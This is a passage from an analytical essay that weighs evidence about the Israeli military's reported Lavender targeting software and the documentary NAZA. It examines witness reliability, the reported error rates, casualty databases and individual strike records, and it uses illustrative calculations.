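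Real-time assessment could sometimes catch the mistake, for example if a drone showed a man at the garage all day or someone listened to the calls. But this stage mostly concerns current conditions, such as whether the target is at home and who is with him, and these don't distinguish a mechanic asleep beside his children from a fighter. The stage did not always work even for checking current conditions, if one of Abraham's sources is right that the air force bombed a house seven hours after the last sign that the target was there.

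The post-strike review comes too late to help the mechanic, but it could protect others if the unit finds out who died and tells the analysts. Abraham's sources said that the military abolished such checks for junior militants. Ben Kimon reports that the IDF denies ignoring the outcomes of strikes. The objection that the witnesses had a limited view is strong here, because a separate unit could have kept reviewing strikes without the analysts' knowledge. The official did not say whether the unit identifies the dead or only assesses the damage to the target.

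Seven stages therefore give fewer than seven chances to catch a wrong name. Suppose analysts pass on 1,000 names, of which 160 are wrong. If each of the five remaining stages before the bombing caught half of the mistakes that reached it, five wrong names would get through. If only verification caught any, and it caught half, 80 would get through.

The IDF's own division of labour supports the second picture. *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* (Shapiro, 2026) quotes the IDF's 1 October rebuttal, which said that the broader process is "not the responsibility of intelligence, but of operational bodies". The IDF meant this as a criticism of intelligence officers who talk about approvals. But if intelligence staff establish who a man is and operational staff decide what to do about him, intelligence staff are the right people to ask about mistaken identity.

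### Whether they all worked in the first stage

The IDF's claim about the interviewees' jobs has varied. The official told i24NEWS that all of them served in the first stage. A week later, in the passage that Shapiro quotes, the IDF said that they "usually refer to only limited, initial stages", which allows for exceptions. Neither claim fits easily with the IDF's insistence that nobody can tell whether these people served at all. The official had not seen the full film and had presumably inferred their jobs from other people's reports of what they said.

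The Guardian rejects the description. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026), the newspaper says some interviewees took part in several stages, including the final approval of strikes. Zlochin, whose opinion piece in the Jewish Chronicle is hostile to the film and to Abraham's earlier reporting, finds this suspicious. He points out that the Guardian's review and interview headlines had presented *NAZA* as a film about Israeli intelligence officers, and that the directors say most of their witnesses worked "behind screens".

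Both statements can be true, since most of the 24 people could be intelligence officers while a few approved strikes. But the Guardian's answer would be much more useful if it included how many approved strikes and which testimony is theirs. Three people who approved strikes could say whether anyone at that level asked how the military knew a man was a fighter. Including them in the film does not help answer that question if they talked only about civilian deaths.

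Zlochin has a stronger case about Abraham's remark, made while promoting the film, that officers who can hear babies crying "still order another strike". Intelligence officers don't normally give that order. In their statement for +972 Magazine, the directors wrote that one officer "gave the clearance to bomb" families he had been listening to. "Clearance" might mean a commander's approval, or it might mean confirming that the target was at home so that someone else could approve the strike, and viewers need to know which. Either way, officers who listened to a house to time a strike were doing something close to the official's real-time assessment, so it is unlikely that every interviewee knew only the first stage.

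Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, an opinion piece for Israel National News, makes the IDF's argument briefly. He says that intelligence and estimates of civilian harm were inputs into operational decisions and that the film treats a partial view of the process as the whole. That is probably true of some scenes, but it is a weak answer to the complaint about Lavender, because a decision based on a wrong input will also be wrong unless somebody checks the input.

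Two critics can speak under their own names and from experience of later stages. Sarit Zehavi, a reserve lieutenant colonel, helped to develop the IDF's method of assessing civilian harm. In *The truth about 'Naza,' or collateral damage*, Zehavi (2026) argues that the filmmakers misread careful efforts to protect civilians and should have asked her. Zlochin cites a published rebuttal by Yair Miron, another reserve lieutenant colonel, based on strike discussions he attended during the war. Both are defending an institution they served, just as some of the film's witnesses are accusing one they served, but the two officers' rank and experience give them some authority on how planners and commanders work.

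The objection to the film's witnesses, that analysts cannot vouch for what commanders did, also applies in reverse to the commanders' accounts. An officer in a strike discussion sees a file with a man's name in it, but not whether the person who supplied the name spent three hours on it or 20 seconds. He therefore cannot vouch for the analysts' work, which is the subject of the insiders' main claim about Lavender.

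### What anonymity costs

The directors said they concealed the interviewees because the soldiers feared that Israel would retaliate against them for exposing damaging information, and would speak only if concealed. The fear seems reasonable, since the military opened an inquiry into the testimony.

The inquiry also bears on whether the witnesses are real. Ynet quotes the IDF as saying of the man who mentioned 500 civilians that "not his service nor his role" could be independently verified. That concerns what outsiders can check, and the IDF's published replies do not say that any particular interviewee never served. Yehoshua (2026), in *IDF seeks Shin Bet help probing NAZA film, possible classified leaks*, reported the next day that the military was examining the testimony attributed to Unit 8200 soldiers, concerns about information security and whether the filmmakers had used classified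 material. An impostor would have no secrets to leak, so the military was at least taking seriously the possibility that these were its own people, though it may only have been making sure.

The witnesses are also unlikely to be impostors, because their accounts resemble what serving and former officers told the New York Times and the Washington Post. The journalists know who their sources are, even though the public does not, so anonymity gives little reason to doubt that these people served.

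Anonymity makes it much harder to judge what each witness was in a position to know. A viewer who hears that nobody checked the names would want to know whether the speaker was an analyst, a verifying officer or a commander's assistant, and in which month. The directors could perhaps have given a job and a date without a name, though in a small unit that might be enough to identify someone. The lack of these details matters most for claims about other people's work, and less for B.'s account of the 20 seconds he himself spent on each target.

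O'Donoghue (2026), in *The Real “NAZA”*, describes a claim that nobody can test. O'Donoghue writes for HonestReporting, which monitors the media for what it sees as bias against Israel, and she wants to discredit the film. In the scene she describes, an interviewee says his unit looked for compromising information about Palestinians who petitioned the International Criminal Court. Abraham asks whether he knows of cases withdrawn because of operations he took part in, and he answers, "Definitely". The filmmakers identify no case, complainant or date. The example does not concern targeting, but it shows how weak the evidence is when an unnamed person gives a one-word answer to a question that already contains the allegation. The accounts of checks on names from Lavender are mostly stronger, because the officers describe a routine in their own words.

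### How much the number of witnesses adds

According to Maariv, the Guardian cites more than 100 sources. Having that many sources helps guard against one person's lie or bad memory, but it helps much less if none of them could see the later checks. If 20 analysts say that nobody rechecked the names they worked on, and none of them could see the verifying officer, their accounts establish only that they did not see any rechecking.

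For that reason, the Guardian's other ways of checking the testimony matter more. i24NEWS reports that the newspaper compared it with leaked classified documents, investigations into individual strikes and accounts from other confidential sources. A document could record what a later officer did, and a strike investigation can sometimes establish who was in the house. These outlets do obtain such material. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* is based on a military intelligence database that lists suspected militants by name. But O'Donoghue reasonably complains that the Guardian has given the public little evidence for the film's gravest claims. Readers have to rely on the newspaper's judgement until they know which document supports which claim.

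Nearly all of the most detailed testimony also comes through Abraham, so any mistake in how he understands military language could recur in all of it. The military official says an interviewee confused a threshold for higher approval with permission to kill. If that is right and Abraham shared the confusion, he would not have corrected it. Agreement between Abraham and the New York Times or the Washington Post is stronger evidence than agreement between two of Abraham's own works, because different reporters asked the questions. But the newspapers describe lapses in some units, not a general approval.

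Not all of Abraham's sources are disaffected soldiers, who may be more willing to talk. *+972 and Local Call*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), reports that some are whistleblowers who want Israelis to know what is happening, while others speak openly because they think everything done in the war is justified. He told Screen Daily something similar about the film, in which some interviewees were ashamed and others took a certain pride in what they had learned in a sensitive unit. A proud officer has no obvious wish to make the military look careless, though he may exaggerate how efficient or ruthless his unit was. When he and a remorseful colleague describe the same brief check, their different biases are less likely to explain their accounts.

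The witnesses' accounts are still a poor guide to how common the practice was, because officers who talk to journalists may not be typical. Suppose that 20 of 200 equally large teams skipped the checks, and that officers in those teams were ten times as likely to talk to a journalist, since an officer whose team checked every name has little to reveal. Just over half of the witnesses would then come from a tenth of the teams. Even if they all told the truth, a reader who took them as typical would greatly overestimate how many teams skipped the checks.

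### The complaint that nobody asked the IDF

The IDF says that the filmmakers never put their allegations to it before the premiere and afterwards refused to give it a copy of the film or details of the incidents. Its spokesman, Brigadier General Effie Defrin, complained in a speech that they had not shared the film, according to The Jerusalem Post. In their statement on the day of the premiere, Abraham and Szor explain why they hid their sources' identities but do not mention asking the military for a response. Szor told Screen Daily that when newspapers had made such allegations before, the IDF spokesman "just denied it". That may explain why they expected little from a reply, but it does not justify going without one.

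Submitting the allegations would have made sense even from the filmmakers' point of view. They could have left out dates and places that might expose a source and still asked whether a second officer had to open the intelligence on each junior militant. Either a specific answer or a refusal to give one would have been useful.

The military did not wait to see the film either. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026) observed that Israel was condemning it when almost nobody had seen it. Not everyone sympathetic to the IDF thinks criticising the filmmakers is enough. In The Jerusalem Post's *Who is responsible for answering lingering IDF questions on Gaza strikes?*, an editor who calls the IDF "the most humane army in the world" argues that it should answer outstanding questions about its strikes.

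The complaint is strongest for claims that were new in the film, such as the approval for 500 civilian deaths. It is much weaker for Lavender, because Abraham and the Guardian both obtained replies from the IDF in April 2024. By the time of the premiere, the military had known for more than two years that officers were describing 20-second checks.

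## What a reported 10 per cent error rate implies about the checks

The officers who described 20-second checks told Abraham that the military allowed such short checks because intelligence staff had found about 90 per cent of names correct in a random sample of several hundred. By the military's own estimate, about one name in ten was wrong, which gives a rough idea of how many mistakes the later checks had to catch.

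### What the sample measured

The staff seem to have measured the list's precision, because they sampled names the software had picked out. That sample can't show how many fighters the software missed. If the staff tested the names before officers vetted them, the sample also can't show how well officers checked names.

"Error rate" can also mean the share of non-fighters who are wrongly listed. If 3,700 of 37,000 listed people are not fighters, 10 per cent of the list is wrong. But those 3,700 are about one in 600 of the non-fighters in a territory of 2.3 million people, so someone could describe the same mistakes as an error rate of under 0.2 per cent.

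The exact sample size is probably the least important unknown. If the staff checked 300 names, the list's true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 87 to 93 per cent, which means roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names out of 37,000. That is a difference of about 2,600 people, but other unknowns could move the error count much further.

The error rate depends on what counted as a correct identification. Abraham reports 90 per cent accuracy in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere he treats the remaining 10 per cent as people outside its military wing. Suppose the staff checked 300 names and found 270 people affiliated with Hamas, 40 of whom were policemen, clerks or former members. Then 90 per cent were affiliated but only 77 per cent were fighters, and at that rate a list of 37,000 would contain about 8,600 people who were not fighters. +972 Magazine's *Why human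 agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* hints at the same problem when it says Lavender misidentifies about 10 per cent of targets "even by its own lax criteria".

Nobody has reported what the staff did with doubtful cases. Suppose that in the same sample they found clear evidence that 240 people were affiliated and 30 were not, and couldn't decide about the other 30. The accuracy would be 90 per cent if they counted the doubtful cases as right, 89 per cent if they left them out, and 80 per cent if they counted them as wrong. The reserve colonel Eichner quoted says that the military rejects a target when it is uncertain, and by that standard 80 per cent is the appropriate figure.

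It is also unclear what the staff compared the names with, since "manually" means only that people did the work. If they listened to recent calls or asked informants, 90 per cent is a respectable result. If they reread the records the software had used, the result mostly shows that the staff and the software drew similar conclusions from the same records.

The error rate also depends on the threshold, which B. said his team lowered on days when it ran short of targets. Suppose the staff took their sample from a list of 20,000 names, 18,000 of them fighters. Lowering the threshold then adds 17,000 people with less evidence against them, of whom 70 per cent are fighters. The longer list contains 7,100 wrong names and its precision is 81 per cent, but an officer who asked how accurate the system was would still be told 90 per cent.

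A correct name can still lead to the wrong person. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) uses the reported Lavender system as an example, without assuming that the reports are true. It distinguishes classification, deciding that a person belongs to an armed group, from identification, finding that person and nobody else. "Affiliation" is a matter of classification. One of Abraham's sources said that people in Gaza changed phones all the time during the war and that nobody could fully rely on the automatic matching of numbers to people. If 90 per cent of the names were right but one in ten of those men had passed on his phone, only 81 per cent of the phones would lead to a fighter. The staff may already have counted such cases as errors, since B. blamed handed-on phones for most of Lavender's mistakes.

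Repetition has made the 90 per cent figure look better established than it is. Ynet took it from the Guardian, and The Conversation noted that the Guardian's story rests on the same sources as Abraham's. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarianism, lists "a 10% identification error margin" among the factors that make Lavender dangerous, as if it were a fixed property of the software. All these accounts rely on one sample that some of the six officers described to journalists.

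The IDF's article does not mention a sample. But the sample would make sense even if Lavender is only a database, since staff could have been checking how many of its entries were correct. The IDF says that it verifies the data.

### The 15 per cent figure from *NAZA*

Screen Daily reports that, according to the film, a "15% error rate" counted as acceptable. That figure is the most error somebody was prepared to accept, while the 10 per cent is the error rate Lavender was reported to have. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that Lavender was worse than Abraham's sources had said, or that it deteriorated. A list with 10 per cent of its names wrong would be within the 15 per cent limit.

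The 15 per cent may also include every kind of failed strike, not only strikes on wrongly named men. For example, if one name in ten is wrong, and one in 18 strikes on correctly named men hits the wrong house, 15 per cent of strikes fail and both figures are true. This is only one way of reconciling them, and the 15 per cent may have nothing to do with Lavender.

If the 15 per cent tolerance did apply to Lavender's names, it would allow 5,550 mistakes on a list of 37,000. A unit that had measured a 10 per cent error rate would then have no reason to look for the mistakes it knew were there.

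### How many mistakes a check would leave

These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of what happened. In this example, the list has 37,000 names, its peak length, and 90 per cent of them are correct, so 33,300 are fighters and 3,700 are not. A careful check removes 80 per cent of the wrong names but also 5 per cent of the right ones. A cursory check removes 20 per cent of the wrong names and none of the right ones.

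| | No check | Cursory check | Careful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters left on the list | 33,300 | 33,300 | 31,635 |
| Other people left on the list | 3,700 | 2,960 | 740 |
| Total left on the list | 37,000 | 36,260 | 32,375 |
| Precision | 90% | 91.8% | 97.7% |
| Share of names rejected | 0% | 2% | 12.5% |

The two checks differ in precision by only six percentage points, but the cursory check leaves four times as many wrong people on the list. A 20 per cent catch rate is also generous for the check B. described, which would catch 370 of the 3,700 people wrongly listed if one in ten of them was a woman.

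At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours. Three officers working consecutive eight-hour shifts would finish in under nine days. If the careful check takes half an hour a name, it needs 18,500 hours. Analysts would find 2,220 more wrong names in the additional 18,300 hours or so, which is a little over eight hours each, or roughly one analyst's working day.

Whether that is too much is partly a legal question. The laws of war require people who plan attacks to do "everything feasible" to verify their targets, and Wolf argues that a precaution is feasible when the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantage. In the illustration, that disadvantage includes the 1,665 fighters whom the careful check wrongly drops, three for every four additional wrong names it finds. Some of those fighters would go on to attack Israeli soldiers. But a day's work could save several lives,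 because a man wrongly listed as a fighter would, by the insiders' account, probably be at home with his family when the bomb fell.

The source who defended Lavender to Abraham was right that an army at war has to ration its analysts. But an analyst who wrongly drops a fighter from the list can add him back when better evidence arrives, whereas nobody can correct the mistake of wrongly keeping someone on it after the strike.

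Wolf also argues that measuring how many wrong names a system produces is itself a precaution, because a commander can then work out what each further precaution would achieve. Halving an error rate of two in ten protects many more civilians than halving a rate of one in 100. By this standard, the staff who took the sample did something useful. But the insiders say the military stopped checking names because of this result, even though an error rate of one in ten is a strong reason to check them.

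The same reasoning gives a rough test for any unit that used the lists. If one name in ten was wrong, analysts who caught most of the mistakes must have rejected more than 5 per cent of names as non-militants. A unit that rejected only 1 or 2 per cent on those grounds was missing most of the mistakes, unless its list was far more accurate than the sample suggested.

Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, judge the system much more harshly. They hold that using such software leads to systematic violations of the laws of war. They published a paper on it, *Automating civilian harm*, in June 2026 and discussed it in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org. According to the *Bericht* (2026) of the Deutsche Vereinigung für Datenschutz, a German data protection association,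 Rehak said in a talk that May that misclassification is part of the structure of these systems, so nobody can attribute it to individual wrong decisions. He argued that an army producing thousands of targets with an error rate factored in can no longer call the result targeted killing.

He is right that the military could not call these mistakes unforeseen once it had measured how often they occurred. But every way of identifying fighters produces errors, including a careful analyst with a paper file, and Wolf points out that software does not necessarily make more. So an error rate is not enough to condemn a system, and it matters more whether anybody then looks for the wrong names. In the abstract of another talk, *AI as moral red herring in warfare*, Rehak (2026) also claims that the "actual goal" of such systems is to produce civilian harm. An error rate can't show that, since the same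 10 per cent could come from malice, haste or poor data. The two researchers rely heavily on the published investigations for their account of Lavender, so their work analyses the insiders' testimony but does not corroborate it.

### When several records share one mistake

Woodcock and Rehak better explain how a wrong name can come to look well supported. Rehak describes Lavender's score as a measure of how closely a person's data resemble those of a few confirmed militants. Woodcock describes it as the probability of membership in an armed group or of "closeness" to one. Wolf takes the reported score to be the probability that a person is an operative. A fighter's brother, who may live in the same house and call the same people, could score high for likeness or closeness without being an operative. A likeness score of 90 does not mean that 90 per cent of the people with that score are fighters.

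The usual way to combine evidence uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a piece of evidence is among fighters than among other men. An analyst starts with the odds that a man is a fighter and multiplies them by the ratio for each new piece of evidence. Multiplying by the full ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other.

Suppose one man in ten in a neighbourhood is a fighter, so the odds for any given man are 1 to 9. The files contain three records about one man. His phone was used to call a known commander, it is in a WhatsApp group with militants, and it was near a training site on several nights. Each kind of record is six times as common among fighters as among other men.

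| How the three records are related | Odds that he is a fighter | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of each other | 6 × 6 × 6 to 9, or 24 to 1 | 96% |
| Partly overlapping, so the last two count for 1.5 each | 6 × 1.5 × 1.5 to 9, or 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| All from a fighter's former phone, so the last two add nothing | 6 to 9, or 1 to 1.5 | 40% |

If the phone used to belong to a fighter, it will carry the records of the call, the WhatsApp group and the training site whoever has it now. In that case, once an analyst knows about the call, the other two records add no new evidence. The man is probably not a fighter, but an officer who counted each record separately would put the chance that he is one at 96 per cent.

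The shared mistake can also be an earlier judgement. Suppose an analyst in 2019 marks a man as a "suspected operative" on thin evidence. A colleague copies the label into a file of addresses, and someone else uses that file to categorise the man's phone calls as contact with Hamas. The three files match, but all of them rest on the 2019 judgement. The mistake also spreads to everyone he phones, because they have now been in contact with a suspected operative.

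Well-designed software can give less weight to records that usually occur together, but it is much less likely to detect that a label was wrong or that a phone got a new user last week.

The IDF says the tools use only intelligence that analysts have already categorised. It lists possible sources including satellite images, intercepted communications, informants, airborne sensors and captured documents. If an informant, an intercepted call and a captured membership list each name the same man separately, he is very probably a fighter. But one kind of source often leads to another. An intercepted call might lead a drone operator to watch a house and film a man coming home. The file then contains two kinds of intelligence, but both depend on the call, and the film shows only that he lives there.

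Going by the IDF's own description, the software can organise the evidence and draw attention to a pattern, but it can't independently confirm what the pattern means, because it has only the records that produced it. Elliott writes that "data aggregation is not 'analysis'". He thinks a list of 37,000 people could have been a useful starting point if the IDF had employed enough analysts to research each of them.

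Those analysts would have to supply the confirmation, either by finding evidence the software had not used, such as a recent recording of the man's voice, or by tracing where the existing records came from. Tracing three records takes a few minutes, but tracing the records behind a score is much harder. Abraham reports that the Unit 8200 commander's book describes "hundreds and thousands" of features that could raise a person's rating. Wolf doubts that a human reviewer could retrace how software of this kind reached its result.

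A mistake can also pass from one program to the next. If Lavender has the wrong phone number for a man, the program that tracks him home will find somebody else's house. Human Rights Watch concluded that four digital tools the military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### What cross-referencing can catch

The best argument for the tools is that comparing sources can expose contradictions that nobody would notice by reading each record separately. Suppose an informant says that a man belongs to a rocket squad that trains on Tuesday nights, but his phone is at the bakery where he works, at the other end of the Gaza Strip, every Tuesday night. An analyst who read only the informant's report would have no reason to doubt it, but software that compared it with the phone's location records would reveal the conflict.

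Evidence like this has a likelihood ratio below 1, because it is rarer among fighters than among other men. If working a night shift at a bakery is a tenth as common among members of the squad as among other men, learning that a man does so would lower the probability that he is a member from 96 per cent to 71. Comparing addresses or identity numbers could similarly separate a militant from a neighbour with the same name. Sylvia, writing for RUSI, explains that militaries also use software to sort and clean raw data, partly because tired people make mistakes.

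Someone has to act on the contradiction, and a single score can hide it. A man with nine incriminating features and a night shift at a bakery might still score above the threshold, and an officer who sees only his name and rating won't learn about the bakery. Designers can include features that lower a score. In one of Wolf's invented examples, being female cuts the probability from 90 per cent to 0.1. Abraham's sources mostly describe features that raise a score. They also say Lavender sometimes listed namesakes, a mistake that good cross-referencing ought to catch.

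## What casualty records and a leaked intelligence database show

Unlike a list of names, which can be tested before anyone acts on it, casualty records cover people who have already died. Some of these records come from the military's own files. In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian used one such file to calculate that at least 83 per cent of the Palestinians killed in Gaza were civilians.

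### How the outlets reached 83 per cent

+972 Magazine reports that the Intelligence Directorate keeps a classified database of 47,653 people in Gaza whom it considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It lists 34,973 people under Hamas and 12,702 under Islamic Jihad, so 22 must appear under both. Intelligence sources said the names come from the groups' own internal documents, which the outlets could not verify. The outlets obtained the totals but not the names.

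By May 2025 the database recorded 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in all. Gaza's Health Ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, had by then counted 53,000 deaths. The outlets assumed that all 8,900 were among the 53,000 and that everyone else was a civilian:

civilian share = (53,000 − 8,900) ÷ 53,000 = 83 per cent

If only the certain deaths count as militants, the civilian share is 86 per cent. The calculation covers roughly the first 19 months of the war. The death toll had passed 73,000 by August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (2026).

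Errors in the death toll would not change the result much. Salo Aizenberg of HonestReporting objects that the toll includes natural deaths and people Hamas killed (Mohr 2025, *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data*). But removing 5,000 such deaths would lower the civilian share only to 81 per cent. The toll may also be too low. The Forward's *There's a shocking new report on civilian deaths in Gaza* cites a review in the medical journal The Lancet that put the true figure up to 40 per cent higher. If none of the additional dead were militants, the civilian share would be 88 per cent.

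The much more serious objection is that the database misses many dead militants. +972 Magazine's own sources concede that it leaves out members whom the military killed but could not identify by name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. Aizenberg says it also omits members of smaller armed groups and men who joined during the war. American intelligence estimates that Hamas recruited 15,000 people during the war. If none of them were in the database, and they died at the same rate as the men who were (about 19 per cent), there would be 2,800 more dead militants and the civilian share would be 78 per cent.

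Aizenberg also objects that the calculation counts members of Hamas's political wing as civilians. More complete records would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about who may be attacked. +972 Magazine says that targeting these members breaks international law, while Israel considers them legitimate targets.

| Militants among the 53,000 dead | Where the number comes from | Civilian share |
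|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | Database, certain deaths | 86% |
| 8,900 | Database, certain and probable deaths | 83% |
| 17,000 | An older estimate by the military's Southern Command | 68% |
| 20,000 | The outgoing chief of staff, January 2025 | 62% |

The Forward suspects the truth may be closer to the last two rows. For the ratio of two civilians to one militant that an IDF spokesman gave in December 2023 to hold, about 17,700 of the dead would have to be militants, or roughly one unnamed militant for every one in the database.

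The larger numbers have a weak basis. The Southern Command had no list of names, and a security source said that early counts relied on commanders reporting how many "terrorists" they had killed. An officer in one battalion said that it had recorded about 100 people it killed in Rafah as terrorists, and that all but two were unarmed. That battalion may have been unusual. Muhammad Shehada, a Palestinian analyst, said that Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials had put their own losses at around 6,500 by December 2024, including the political wing. The officials have reasons to understate their losses, but their figure is much closer to the database's than the larger numbers are. If the ministry's toll is about right, the civilian share was probably somewhat below 83 per cent, but it would be as low as two-thirds only if thousands of the dead were militants whom nobody has named.

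The IDF confirmed that the database existed and, in its first statement, to +972 Magazine and Local Call, did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, it said it wanted to "rephrase" its answer and called the figures incorrect, but did not give the correct number. In the version Mohr quotes, the IDF said it estimates militant deaths by assessing strike damage and cross-referencing sources, including the armed groups' documents. If so, the database is only one input to a larger count, which could legitimately be higher.

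### Is the database Lavender?

None of the published accounts equates the database with Lavender, and +972 Magazine's article on the database does not mention Lavender. The two could easily be related, since the Intelligence Directorate runs the database and Unit 8200, which is part of the directorate, set Lavender's criteria. Lavender may also draw on captured documents, which the IDF lists among its analysts' sources.

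The best reason to think the database and Lavender's list are different is how names get into them. The database's names reportedly come from membership documents, whereas insiders say Lavender picked names by score. The database has 47,653 names and Lavender's list peaked at about 37,000, but this difference proves little because Lavender's list grew and shrank with its threshold. Timing is also weak evidence that they are different. Lavender was in use in October 2023, and the security source said the military adopted the database for counting deaths only after relying on commanders' estimates, but the list of names may be older than that use.

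If the database is separate from Lavender, it could expose some of Lavender's mistakes. A civilian whom Lavender wrongly listed and the air force killed would not normally appear in Hamas's membership documents, so the outlets' calculation would correctly count him as a civilian. But if a man left Hamas in 2019, and the military captured an old list and nobody updated his entry, the calculation would count him as a militant. A source said that each death recorded as certain has a specific piece of intelligence attached to it. That intelligence supports recording the man as dead but does not establish whether he was still a fighter.

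### Why the civilian share cannot measure the checks

A high civilian share of deaths can come from bombing the wrong men, bombing the right men at home with their families, or both. In this invented example, three armies each bomb 100 men whom their analysts have named as fighters.

| | Names that were right | Other people killed per strike | Fighters killed | Civilians killed | Civilian share |
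|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army A | 100 | 5 | 100 | 500 | 83% |
| Army B | 50 | 2 | 50 | 250 | 83% |
| Army C | 17 | 0 | 17 | 83 | 83% |

Army A's analysts made no mistakes and its commanders bombed families. Army C never killed a bystander, but its analysts were wrong about five men in six. The general relationship is

civilian share = 1 − p ÷ (1 + h)

where p is the share of names that were right and h is the average number of other people killed in each strike. The database investigation supplies the left-hand side, and nobody can work out p from that without knowing h.

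The real war is harder still to analyse. A strike on the home of a correctly identified man who is out kills only civilians, so in the totals it looks the same as a strike on the wrong man. Many people also died in attacks unrelated to any named target, including shelling, gunfire and strikes on tunnels and towers. A low civilian share would not show that the names were right, either. If an army struck only men who were alone on the road, and half its names were wrong, its civilian share would be 50 per cent, which might look low beside Gaza's.

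The figure is much better evidence of how deadly the campaign was for civilians. Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala Conflict Data Programme, which tracks deaths in wars worldwide, told +972 Magazine that such a high proportion was very unusual for a whole war. A separate estimate for the offensive that began in March 2025 is even higher, with data from the conflict monitor ACLED implying that about 15 of every 16 people killed were civilians, according to The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025).

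### Records of individual strikes

To separate the two causes, a researcher needs to know whom the military was aiming at in each strike and who died. The most detailed public records for the first weeks of the war are in *Patterns of harm analysis* by Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm from military action. Airwars examined 606 incidents between 7 and 31 October 2023 that together killed at least 5,139 civilians. It looked for any public sign that one of the dead was a militant, such as a statement by an armed group, the group's emblem on a coffin or a photograph in uniform.

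They found that a militant certainly or probably died in 26 of the 606 incidents. Those 26 killed at least 522 civilians and between 32 and 60 militants, so about 90 to 94 per cent of the dead were civilians. On the whole, these strikes were probably not cases of mistaken identity, though the militant killed may not have been the man the military was after. They show that civilians can make up an extremely high share of a campaign's dead even when the military identifies its targets correctly.

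The other 580 incidents are harder to interpret. The target may have been a building or a tunnel, or a person who was out at the time. It may also have been a civilian whom the military mistook for a fighter, or a fighter whose family and comrades never publicly identified him as one. Airwars assumes that a person was a civilian unless it finds evidence to the contrary, and it does not accept the attacker's word alone. That is a sensible rule for counting victims, but it means the 580 incidents are not a count of wrong identifications.

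The records also leave out strikes that killed only militants. At the rate NPR reported, the military would have hit about 7,500 targets in those 25 days, many times the number of incidents Airwars had published. Another count, on the United Nations information service ReliefWeb, includes strikes that harmed only armed actors. It lists 299 air strikes for October 2023, 276 of which harmed civilians. But it is based on English-language news, which mostly covers the deadliest attacks, so 276 in 299 is not a fair estimate of how often strikes harmed civilians.

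Israel had officially acknowledged only six of the 26 strikes in which Airwars found evidence of a dead militant. The IDF also posted footage of 1,219 strikes up to the end of August 2024. Airwars and Sky News located 70 of these and matched 17 to reported civilian deaths, according to Nieman Lab. Airwars counts at least 448 civilians killed in those 17 strikes. The IDF told Sky News that many of the investigation's claims were baseless speculation (*Israel has published hundreds of airstrike videos*, 2024).

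Where the military did name a target, it was rarely the kind of man whom insiders say it stopped checking:

- **Al-Taj tower, 25 October 2023.** Airwars identified at least 101 dead civilians, 44 of them children. Middle East Eye reports that the military said it was targeting a Hamas tunnel, so no man's identity was at issue. Airwars' records don't include which software, if any, suggested the tunnel.
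- **Jabalia, 31 October 2023.** The military named its target as the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari, and Airwars counts at least 126 civilians killed. According to Common Dreams, the IDF spokesman said the strike also killed "scores" of militants, while a Hamas spokesman denied that any senior commander was there.
- **Bureij, 17 October 2023.** Airwars records 92 civilians and two militants killed. This is probably the strike on the brigade commander Ayman Nofal.

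How carefully the military identified a senior commander like Biari is a poor guide to how it identified a 22-year-old with a high score.

### The data on the evacuation website

In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found operational data in the source code of a public website where the Israeli military posted evacuation instructions for Gaza's residents. The data divided the territory into 620 blocks. For each block, it included population figures that matched a census about ten years old, information on civilians' movements and the military's presence, a running total of attacks, and the surnames of the largest extended families.

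The recorded troop positions matched the front line of mid-November 2023. Reporters visiting an Israeli command centre in October 2023 had seen a map with the same number of sections, coloured by how many residents had left. Human Rights Watch thinks the data belonged to this monitoring system and to tools for projecting civilian harm, but could not confirm this. The military did not answer the detailed questions the organisation sent on 13 May 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024).

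The data contains attack totals and no individual targets, so it can't show whether anyone checked a target's identity. It is relevant to the other check, the estimate of expected civilian deaths. Suppose the old census puts nine people in a house, and phone signals suggest that two-thirds of the block has left. Officers who applied the block's average would expect to find three people at home. But Airwars found that in October 2023 extended families typically gathered in whichever home they thought safest, and if this family had taken in its cousins, there might be 25 people there. The estimate would then be least accurate for the fullest houses. Phone signals would add errors too, because Israel had cut the electricity people needed to charge their phones. It is unknown whether officers calculated expected deaths this way for any particular strike.

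### What the IDF has published from its reviews

The military is better placed than any outsider to find out whom it killed, and it says it tries to. In its 1 October 2026 rebuttal of *NAZA*, quoted by Ben Kimon, the IDF said its assessments after strikes "have prompted reviews of hundreds of incidents" and provide a basis for lessons learned.

Firstpost reports that in August 2024 the IDF was already saying that its fact-finding body had collected information on "hundreds of incidents". On 19 August 2026, the military said that this body had reviewed about 150 and that prosecutors had reached decisions on five, according to i24NEWS's *IDF investigates 5 incidents in which civilians were killed during Gaza war* (2026). The decisions on the three best-known cases came between 17 months and more than two and a half years after the deaths. In October 2026 BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking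 unit, identified 254 incidents over three years that the IDF had said it was reviewing, and found that the IDF had not announced the results of hundreds of inquiries. According to another report of the BBC's findings, the 254 include incidents in Lebanon, the West Bank and Israel.

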